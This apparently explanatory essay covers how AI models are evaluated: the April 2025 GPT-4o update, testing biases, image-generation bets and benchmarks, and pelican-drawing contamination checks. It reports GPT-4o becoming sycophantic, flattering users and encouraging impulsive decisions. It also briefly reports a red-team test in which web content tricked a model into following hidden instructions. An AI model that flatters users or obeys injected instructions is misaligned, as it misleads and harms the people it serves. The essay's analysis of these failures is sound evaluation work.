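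TechRadar's writer was moved by the story. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* described a divided reception and asked whether the post was just an attempt to sell subscriptions. Jim Phelan and Stefan Iversen read the story and discussed it at length for Project Narrative (2025), a group of literary scholars at Ohio State University. These readers could judge the story but not the model, which had no public name or release date. Altman did not say how many stories he had read, how many prompts he had tried or what settings he had used, although OpenAI had disclosed more about the unicorn story six years earlier.

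The prompt may have helped too. The story opens with the narrator admitting that it "comes with instructions", which would be a flaw in most fiction but works as a technique in metafiction about an AI. If Altman reported the process accurately, the model wrote at least one story that some readers admired, on a subject that suited it. We can't tell from this whether it could write well on other subjects or in other genres, such as comedy.

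### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By April 27, the company had realised that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. As a joke, one user proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential".

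OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. To make an update, staff first train an existing model on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

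OpenAI put candidate models through four kinds of review before a launch.

| Review | What it involved | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks, which staff called vibe checks | Long conversations with experienced model designers, who judged whether the replies felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
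| Safety evaluations | Mainly tests of whether malicious users could get harmful help, plus questions about subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy among them |
| A/B tests | A trial with a small number of users, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few testers were uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

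OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination could block future launches, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed its written principles. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

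*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a slightly different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to OpenAI, its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the reporters' sources are right, the testers had identified the fault and were overruled, which is a failure of decision-making more than of testing.

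### Why developers' own tests flatter their models

The GPT-2 labels addressed the selection of outputs, which researchers later studied in an experiment with poems, but not the selection of prompts. A developer who tries forty prompts once each and shows the five that went well can honestly label all five "first try".

A list of an older model's failures makes a new model look better than it is, as does a test set built from questions that existing models got wrong. Even if the two models are identical and each succeeds half the time on every prompt, the new one will get about half of the list right and seem much better.

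A security test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic made available only to partners in April 2026, used attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.6. Professional attackers looked for web content that would trick Opus 4.6 into following hidden instructions, and succeeded in 80% of 148 test environments. The same attacks worked on Mythos Preview in only one environment. Anthropic cautioned that they might miss weaknesses specific to the new model. The improvement is probably still large, since the attacks also worked on a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 55% of environments.

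Developers can also tune a model on the prompts they use to judge it, sometimes without meaning to. A team might have ten favourite prompts and twenty candidate versions of a model, each of which would succeed on 70% of such prompts in the long run. If the results are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one version will get nine or ten right. The team will prefer that version, but its score will fall on new prompts. In practice the versions would tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. Private testing of many versions can distort public leaderboards in the same way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down by their test scores.

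OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings from users both as a reward signal in training GPT-4o and as one of the measures in the A/B test. This is similar to tuning a model on the private list of prompts used to test it. Training had pushed the model towards whatever earned a thumbs-up, so a good rating in the test was poor evidence that the replies had improved in any other way.

Altman knew that his own company's new model had written the story. A reader in that position may see an odd phrase as daring but dismiss it as a glitch if it came from last year's model. We don't know how much this affected his verdict, because nobody gave him the story unlabelled among others. Hiding the labels would take little effort and would also help with factual tests, since people check a claim less carefully when they expect it to be right.

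Shared taste among testers is harder to fix. OpenAI chose its spot-checkers because they had absorbed the company's principles for model behaviour, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. The same reasoning applies to ten samples from one prompt. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The April testers and the users in the A/B test disagreed, and which group was right depends on whether the aim was to please users or to follow OpenAI's principles.

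Staff are also unusually good at prompting. Alec Radford, who worked on GPT-2, told VentureBeat that the model did better with more context and even capital letters helped. People who have worked with a model for months learn dozens of such tricks and may stop noticing that they use them. Their results are a fair guide to what the model can do, but someone who types a hurried, misspelled request will usually get worse results.

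Developers sometimes test a different model from the one users get. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could run online influence campaigns, it used a version with less safety training to measure raw ability. That version completed 59.5% of the steps in one scenario and 42.1% in another, while the fully trained version refused and scored close to zero. Anthropic chose and reported this difference, but one can also arise from the way a company builds its product. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passed some requests to an older Opus model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports the company's early estimate that at least 95% of sessions used only Fable's replies. In the rest, a user could be judging the older model without realising it.

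Commercial incentives make most of these biases worse, even when nobody lies. A team under pressure to launch will look for a better prompt after a bad result and stop testing after a good one. Incentives also affect what a company measures. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was paying close attention to how often people returned to ChatGPT, and users of the sycophantic version were more likely to come back every day, so the flattery counted as an improvement on that measure. Competition with ChatGPT also gave Google a reason to advertise Bard before its outside testers had started work.

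### Faults that nobody had written a test for

Even so, developers have a good reason to keep trying their models by hand. A formal test can find only the kind of fault it was designed to find, whereas a person chatting with a model may notice any kind. The GPT-4o update seems to be a good example, because the spot checks were the only one of the four reviews that found a problem.

The GPT-4o case proves that hands-on testing can detect a fault that a developer's other tests have missed, but judging its reliability would also require knowing how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If ten testers each have an independent 10% chance of disliking a good update, at least one will object 65% of the time, and a company that obeyed every objection would hold back most of its good updates. The GPT-4o testers became famous because they were right, and OpenAI has not published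 a list of false alarms.

OpenAI also does not publish the problems its testers miss. The rollback returned ChatGPT users to a version from late March. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included the March version. Unless testers objected to that version too and were overruled, their spot checks had missed a milder case of the same fault a month earlier. An evaluation for sycophancy could also have caught the problem without relying on human intuition. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

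Jessica Hullman, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, accepts that experts may be better than benchmarks at noticing subtle shifts in behaviour. But she doubts that their judgements are stable, or that a feeling about a model's personality is a good guide to an update's risk. Views of what is appropriate differ between people and change as they learn what models can do. Some of the disagreement may be impossible to remove, because nobody has defined precisely what the testers are meant to judge.

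Another case is better evidence for hands-on testing because OpenAI followed up people's impressions with counts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation had revealed the habit. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and when OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common.

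The numbers did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not find the cause until the habit had grown much worse in GPT-5.4. Replies to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in other replies. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creatures and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality had favoured those with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The habit had also spread to replies without that personality.

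The investigators also searched the training data for other creatures. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same tic, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which the investigators could not have established from impressions alone. Counting mentions also lets developers check whether a fix has worked. OpenAI needed such a check because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed how often the model mentioned goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Anyone who runs GPT-5.5 without that instruction may therefore see a noticeably different style than Codex users do.

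### Qualitative testing in 2026

Developers still publish impressions alongside their scores. In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe, an early tester, that Fable 5 had changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. The two-month figure is an estimate, since nobody did the work by hand, and Anthropic did not report how many customers had tried something similar and failed. Like the unicorn story, the anecdote is evidence of capability on a selected task.

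Anthropic was more careful about the status of such evidence in the system card for Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's testing. The card has a chapter of staff impressions, partly because the public could not try the model. *Section 7*, an online summary of that chapter, describes the observations as illustrations rather than evidence. They include that the model wrote dense, technical prose by default and was less sycophantic than its predecessors. Some of the descriptions came from Mythos Preview itself after it had read what employees wrote about it in internal chats, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

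Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations, and one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. The survey was small, and the participants knew which model they were judging. But the card includes how many people did not share the most favourable view, whereas a launch post could have quoted only the person who held it.

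Impressions of a model also depend on the developer attributing each output to the right model. Anthropic later corrected the card to remove a quotation credited to Mythos Preview that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The public could hardly have caught the mistake by trying the prompt, since they had no access to Mythos Preview.

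## Famous test prompts turned into controlled tests

A developer can choose the prompts for a launch page after seeing how the model handles them. A widely known prompt prevents this, because anyone can run it on a new model and compare the result with older ones. But the developer knows the prompt too, and can train the model on it. This suspicion applies to two of the best-known informal tests, a bet about five pictures and a request for a pelican on a bicycle.

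### A bet on five pictures

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in 2022, could draw almost any object but often gave one object's properties to another. The blogger Scott Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. Most of these objects appeared in the pictures, but in the wrong arrangement. The model lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to give each object the properties and relations that the prompt assigns to it. Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve the problem within months. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought a solution would need something like an internal model of the world, and in June 2022 they bet $100.

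Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, the bettors would use the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, to generate ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen, who had proposed the rule about successes and failures during the GPT-3 dispute, would settle any disagreement.

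DALL-E 2 had failed all five prompts. The table shows how later generators did, and who judged them.

| Picture requested | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Branwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
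| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

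Alexander announced after three months that he had won, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. People with access to Google's unreleased image generators, Imagen and Parti, had run the prompts for him. By his count, Imagen got three right and Parti got two, with Parti's third success coming in the eleventh image, just past the limit of ten. Imagen would not generate humans, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, but many of his readers did not. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI outputs, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat, and Alexander agreed to wait.

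DALL-E 3 was one prompt short of winning in January 2024, while none of Midjourney's 50 pictures was correct. At the end of that year, Alexander counted three successes for Google's Imagen 3, which would have been enough, but he could not reach Chen for a ruling. Another user who tried Imagen 3 that December generated only four images per prompt and counted four successes, because he also accepted the fox. The argument ended when a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o on June 1, 2025. All five pictures were right, on the first try according to Alexander. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

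### How the raters judged the pictures

Surge AI first showed its raters some of the 2022 Imagen pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody who saw the astronaut picture mentioned the lipstick in its prompt. One rater described the llama's bell as around its neck and another as hanging from its snout, but nobody mentioned its tail, where the bell was supposed to be. The key should have been in the raven's mouth but was in the robot's hand, and raters took it for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut.

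Someone who knows that a picture is meant to show lipstick may accept a reddish smudge. Having people guess the prompt from the picture guards against this bias, but the method is too strict to settle a bet, because people leave out details that they would accept if asked. None of the guesses for the cat picture mentioned a factory, or that the robot was looking at the cat. But when raters saw the prompt next to the pictures, nine out of ten accepted one of the cat pictures as accurate.

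Surge AI therefore based its verdict on direct judgements. Ten raters looked at each picture with its prompt, and a picture passed if most of them called it accurate. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because some thought the object near its tail was a globe. The terms of the bet required a scene to be correct in every detail but did not specify how many people had to agree. Imagen would have scored two if half the raters had been enough, and zero if all ten had needed to agree, since one rater thought even the best cat picture didn't look like an oil painting.

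For the 2024 test, Surge AI used five raters and ten pictures per prompt. Two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures nearly matched the prompt, so the company showed them, without the prompt, to people whose job was to write detailed image prompts. They described one as showing a fox with red lipstick floating in front of the astronaut. In the other, they saw the astronaut holding the fox, but with a cherry or a tongue at its mouth instead of lipstick. Both pictures failed because the prompt required the astronaut to be holding the fox and the fox to be wearing lipstick.

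### A lenient rule

The bet counted the best of ten images, so it tested capability rather than typical performance. Suppose a generator gets any one image right 10% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in ten images, q, is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%. If the five prompts are equally hard, its chance of passing at least three, and so winning the bet, is 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵, which is 33.6% + 31.4% + 11.7%, or about 77%.

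| Share of images the generator gets right | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt | Chance of winning with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 50% |

With one image per prompt, a generator would need to be right about 65% of the time to have the same 77% chance.

This calculation leaves out how much the prompts differed in difficulty. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%, and a generator with that success rate on every prompt would almost certainly have won. But nine of the 11 correct pictures showed cats in top hats, and the other two showed farmers. A generator can do very well on one combination and never manage another that seems similar.

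GPT-4o did much better than the rule required. By the earlier method for small samples, five successes in five tries rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate below about 55% on prompts like these. That would be good evidence of typical performance if the prompts had been randomly drawn and new to the model, but they had been on a popular blog for three years.

### Marcus's objection and Alexander's reply

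Gary Marcus had argued with Alexander about compositionality since 2022 but had not taken part in the bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he accepted that Alexander had won but objected to the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality, which does not follow from success on a few prompts. Published prompts can contaminate training data, and a developer can pay people to produce extra examples of what a model is known to get wrong. Even without such training, a correct output can come from many mechanisms, and a test of five prompts can't distinguish between them.

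Marcus then looked for failures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had both arms and the bear had two heads. Marcus found about half a dozen such counterexamples in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

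In *Image generation*, an article published on June 22, 2025, Marcus had also tested Google's Imagen 4. The model failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, a prompt he had made well known in 2022. It also could not draw a watch showing 3:20, probably because watches in advertisements usually show 10:10. Marcus conceded that a skilled user could get almost any picture by adjusting the prompt. But he complained that nobody could count on the system to interpret a given prompt correctly, which is a claim about typical performance.

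These failures show that GPT-4o had not mastered every picture someone could describe. They are weaker evidence that it had memorised the five prompts from the bet. Marcus's stage scene calls for more figures than any of those prompts, most with an unusual number of limbs, heads or wheels, so it is harder as well as new. A fairer test for memorisation would use new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus tried one, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. He chose his other examples because they failed, and did not report how many other prompts he had tried.

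Alexander's claim was also broader than the bet. He thinks matching patterns is not fundamentally different from understanding, and that models progress from shallow patterns to deeper ones. In the post, he gave his own example of a failure, in which GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected the problem to disappear when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue.

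Image generators from 2026 handle most detailed prompts well, but not perfectly. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compared four of them on 48 detailed descriptions. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, scored 82.3. On average, each left out one requirement for every two pictures. The two weaker models scored about 65 and often miscounted. On a prompt for a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools, FLUX.2 scored 93.2 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 3.6.

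To separate familiarity from difficulty, a tester needs many new prompts that differ in known ways, and can generate them from templates.

### GenEval's 553 prompts

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a test built from six templates. A program filled their slots at random from 80 kinds of everyday object, 11 colours, the numbers two to four, and four relative positions. The last column below gives the best score on each task among the generators tested.

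| Task | Prompts | Example | Best score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | A backpack | 98% |
| Two objects | 99 | A baseball bat and a fork | 74% |
| Counting | 80 | Three apples | 66% |
| Colour | 94 | A black teddy bear | 86% |
| Position | 100 | A toothbrush below a pizza | 15% |
| Two colours | 100 | A green tennis racket and a black dog | 35% |

The template for two coloured objects alone allows nearly 700,000 prompts. Doing well on a random hundred of them supports a conclusion about the rest, which doing well on five handwritten prompts could not. Many of the combinations are also rare in real life. When Ghosh and colleagues used software to search a huge collection of internet images for the best match to each prompt, it found no correct match for any prompt in the two-colour task. A generator that only copied its training pictures would have done badly on that task.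 However, the 553 prompts are public, so a developer could train on them, and anyone worried about this would have to generate new prompts from the templates.

Because the scenes are simple, software can check them. Each generator draws four images per prompt. An object detector, a program trained to find and outline objects in photographs, lists what is in each image. For a counting prompt, the scoring program compares the number of detected objects with the number requested. For a position prompt, it compares the coordinates of the objects' centres. For a colour prompt, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses a second program, CLIP, which matches images with text, to pick the most likely colour. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt. The overall score is the average of the six task scores.

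Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of five human annotators for each of 1,200 images. The software's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other (88%). When all five annotators agreed, the software's verdict matched theirs 91% of the time.

The controlled prompts also revealed patterns in the errors that the raven and llama prompts alone could not have established. One generator, IF-XL, tended to put the first object mentioned on the left, whatever position the prompt specified. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was more likely than IF-XL to swap the colours of two objects.

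### Benchmark drift

By 2025, developers routinely reported GenEval scores for new generators and presented gains of two or three points as progress. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the scores were still accurate by running GenEval on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025 and having three people judge each picture. For the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval's software gave 44.8% and people gave 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the software gave 75.4% and people gave 93.1%, a difference of 17.7 points. The software also ranked Gemini below another generator, Bagel, while people ranked it above.

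Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to a change in the images, since the detector and CLIP were trained on older pictures and can no longer recognise what newer generators produce. The benchmark also had some weaknesses from the start. A suitcase under a table overlaps the table in the picture, so a program that compares positions may mark it wrong, and gaps in an object with holes can cause errors in the colour check.

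Most of the gap also has a simpler explanation. Suppose the software misjudged 17% of images, in line with its 83% agreement in 2023, and was equally likely to err on good and bad images. If people judged a share h of a generator's images to be correct, the software's score would be 0.83h + 0.17(1 − h). When the generator is weak, the bad images passed by mistake nearly offset the good images failed by mistake. A strong generator produces hardly any bad images, so almost all the errors lower its score.

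| Generator | Human score | GenEval's score | Score expected with a constant 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 78.4% |

This rough calculation comes within four points of every score in the table, so most of the drift could have happened even if the software had stayed as accurate as it was in 2023. That can't explain all of the drift, though, because people rated Gemini and Qwen-Image almost equally, while GenEval scored Gemini six points lower. Something about Gemini's pictures seems to make the software less accurate.

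GenEval can no longer separate the best generators. Many of them now come with software that adds detail to a short prompt before the generator draws the picture. With rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest generators to be correct. That leaves room for very few further gains of two or three points, and the test's scoring errors are much larger than such gains. By September 2026, *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on a new generator, listed GenEval among its "legacy" tests and warned that GenEval's rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences.

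### GenEval 2

GenEval 2, the replacement by Kamath and colleagues, keeps the templates but makes the prompts longer. It measures a prompt's length in "atoms", which are its objects, attributes, numbers and relations. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. There are 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten atoms. The 40 objects include 20 that were not in the original detector's training categories, and counts go up to seven. Because length varies while the vocabulary stays the same, researchers can test Alexander's suggestion that generators lose track of long instructions.

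Human judges found that the best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, the generator would satisfy 62% of the three-atom prompts and 20% of the ten-atom prompts, for an average of 38% over all the lengths, close to the observed score. Small error rates on individual atoms are therefore enough to produce a low score for whole prompts, even without any special inability to combine things.

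Generators drew the right objects and usually gave them the right attributes, but had trouble with counting, spatial relations and actions such as chasing. Qwen-Image got 99% of objects right but only 60% of relative positions. On the longest prompts, the average score of the four newest generators was close to zero.

GenEval 2 also has a new scoring method, Soft-TIFA. A model that answers questions about images gets one question for each atom, such as how many pigs there are, and Soft-TIFA records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The score for a prompt with n atoms is the geometric mean of these probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). Kamath and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct image would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a popular method that uses a single question about the entire prompt.

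Kamath and colleagues also tried both methods with question-answering models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With a single question, each model judged images less accurately if they came from generators released after it. The decline was smaller with one question per atom. The decline is better evidence than the growing gap in GenEval's scores that changes in the images matter, because this measure of accuracy does not depend on how many of the images are correct. They expect that Soft-TIFA may eventually drift too.

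A Soft-TIFA score can exceed the percentage of pictures that are entirely correct. If nine of a picture's ten atoms are certainly right and the tenth has a 1% probability of being right, the picture is almost certainly wrong, but the geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 0.63. This probably helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a Soft-TIFA score of 44.6 when people judged only 31.0% of its pictures to be entirely correct.

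### An audit of recorded failures

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) built a system, *EPIC*, that works roughly as Alexander imagined. EPIC turns the prompt into a list of requirements, draws a picture and checks each requirement with separate tools. If something is wrong, it either edits the picture or starts again, up to 32 attempts. On GenEval 2, it raised the Soft-TIFA score of one generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, from 34.2 to 71.5. Drawing 32 pictures and letting another model choose the best raised the score to only 41.6. This supports Alexander's guess that checking would help with long prompts. But when people compared pictures for a different set of 200 prompts, they did not significantly prefer EPIC's to those drawn in one pass, so the benefit may be limited to prompts with many checkable parts.

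Mun and colleagues also ran EPIC on the original GenEval, whose software marked 227 of its 2,212 pictures as failures. They used GPT-5.5, a much newer model, to re-evaluate those 227 pictures, and it marked 190 of them (83.7%) as correct.

| Task | Recorded failures | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colour | 41 | 29 |
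| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two colours | 90 | 75 |

In many cases the old detector had missed an object that was plainly there, such as a stop sign or a baseball bat. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, and GenEval's software had passed no bad pictures, EPIC's real failure rate was under 2% instead of about 10%.

The audit covers only pictures that GenEval rejected, so it doesn't show how many bad ones GenEval accepted. The 83.7% figure applies only to EPIC, which had already removed most pictures with obvious mistakes. With a weaker generator, more of the recorded failures would be real. GPT-5.5 was the only judge. Its verdicts are more believable because they agree with the human ratings that Kamath and colleagues collected for other generators, but no person checked these 190 pictures for the audit.

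### Harder prompts in late 2026

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) makes testing harder again by including at least one very demanding requirement in each prompt, rather than by adding atoms. The researchers wrote its 801 prompts with the help of AI. Examples of the requirements are 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best dedicated image generator, Nano Banana Pro, satisfied all the requirements in 23.9% of the tasks that could be scored, and OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%. By comparison, recent generators score around 90% on GenEval.

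Hu and colleagues used a more careful scoring method than asking a model judge a single question. For the dice, Gemini 2.5 Flash draws a box around each one and checks that the boxes fit. An ordinary program then counts the dice and adds up their numbers. On 117 difficult questions, this procedure agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the same model answered directly.

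Hu and colleagues leave a task out of a generator's score if Gemini can't locate the objects in the picture after several tries. Weaker generators lose more tasks this way, and some of the excluded pictures must have been bad, so the weaker generators' published scores are probably inflated relative to those of stronger ones.

The results also show that many failures came from not working out what to draw, rather than from drawing it badly. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the pictures, the score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that required a calculation, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image generator could often draw the dice once the language model had worked out which numbers to show. On spatial tasks, however, rewriting lowered the score from 18.4% to 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code for a web page, scored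 40.5%, higher than any image generator, but its pictures were rated less beautiful than those of GPT-Image-2.5.

GenOlympiad supports Marcus's point about mastery. More than a year after the bet ended, people could still write prompts that the best image generators usually failed. On scenes that contradict common sense, the category closest to a horse riding an astronaut, Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8% and GPT-Image-1 scored 5.2%. But the prompts were chosen for difficulty, so these scores don't measure performance on ordinary requests. They also don't show that the limits are permanent, since successive versions of the leading generators have improved on the same prompts.

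### The pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, has given nearly every major new model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture as a text list of shapes with coordinates and colours, so a language model can draw one by writing code. This picture is difficult to draw because the bicycle's frame must connect the right parts and a pelican's body is not suited to pedalling. Willison started the test as a joke, but his pelicans became a regular part of online discussions about new models.

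Readers kept asking Willison whether AI companies had started to train models to draw pelicans riding bicycles. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that companies that did so would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try other animals on other vehicles, and a large drop in quality would reveal that the company had trained for the test. He also pointed out that the pelicans were still bad and quoted an OpenAI employee's denial. At that point, he had only occasionally tested other animals.

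In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) carried out the full comparison by combining eight animals with six vehicles, keeping the rest of Willison's wording almost unchanged. Seven models, each from a different company, drew each of the 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 drawings. The models all ran at a temperature of 1 with the same requested reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

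The simple averages showed no sign of special training. Pelicans came sixth out of eight animals, bicycles came fifth out of six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48 combinations. But some things are harder to draw than others, so a model trained heavily on pelicans might still draw them no better than cats. Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once.

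His model contains the following parts:

score = company + combination + pelican boost + bicycle boost + extra boost for both + error

The company term accounts for some models drawing better than others in general. The 48 combination terms account for how hard each animal is to draw on each vehicle. Each company also has three boosts, which measure how much better it does on pelicans, on bicycles and on a pelican riding a bicycle than its general level and the difficulty of the drawing would predict.

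Suppose pelicans on bicycles average 3.5 points across all companies, and one company's drawings are usually 0.4 points better than average. Its pelicans on bicycles should then score about 3.9. If its pelicans on other vehicles score 0.1 points higher than expected (a pelican boost), and its bicycles with other riders score 0.2 points higher (a bicycle boost), the prediction rises to 4.2. If its pelicans on bicycles actually score 4.6, the remaining 0.4 points are the extra boost for that combination. A company that had trained on Willison's prompt should have a large extra boost, large boosts for pelicans and bicycles, or both.

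There are 21 estimates, three boosts for each of seven companies. The pelican boosts ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. The largest extra boost for the exact combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The only estimate that passed the usual 5% threshold was for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which drew bicycles 0.27 points better than predicted (p = 0.022).

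With 21 tests at a threshold of 5%, chance alone should produce about one such result. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting at least one would be 66%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.002. The p-value for Gemini's bicycles is well above that. Someone who had tested only Gemini, and only on bicycles, could easily have reported the result as a discovery.

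Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, and no other combination had every drawing facing the same way. But 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings faced right, and two other combinations had only one drawing facing the other way. With 48 combinations, one such result is not surprising.

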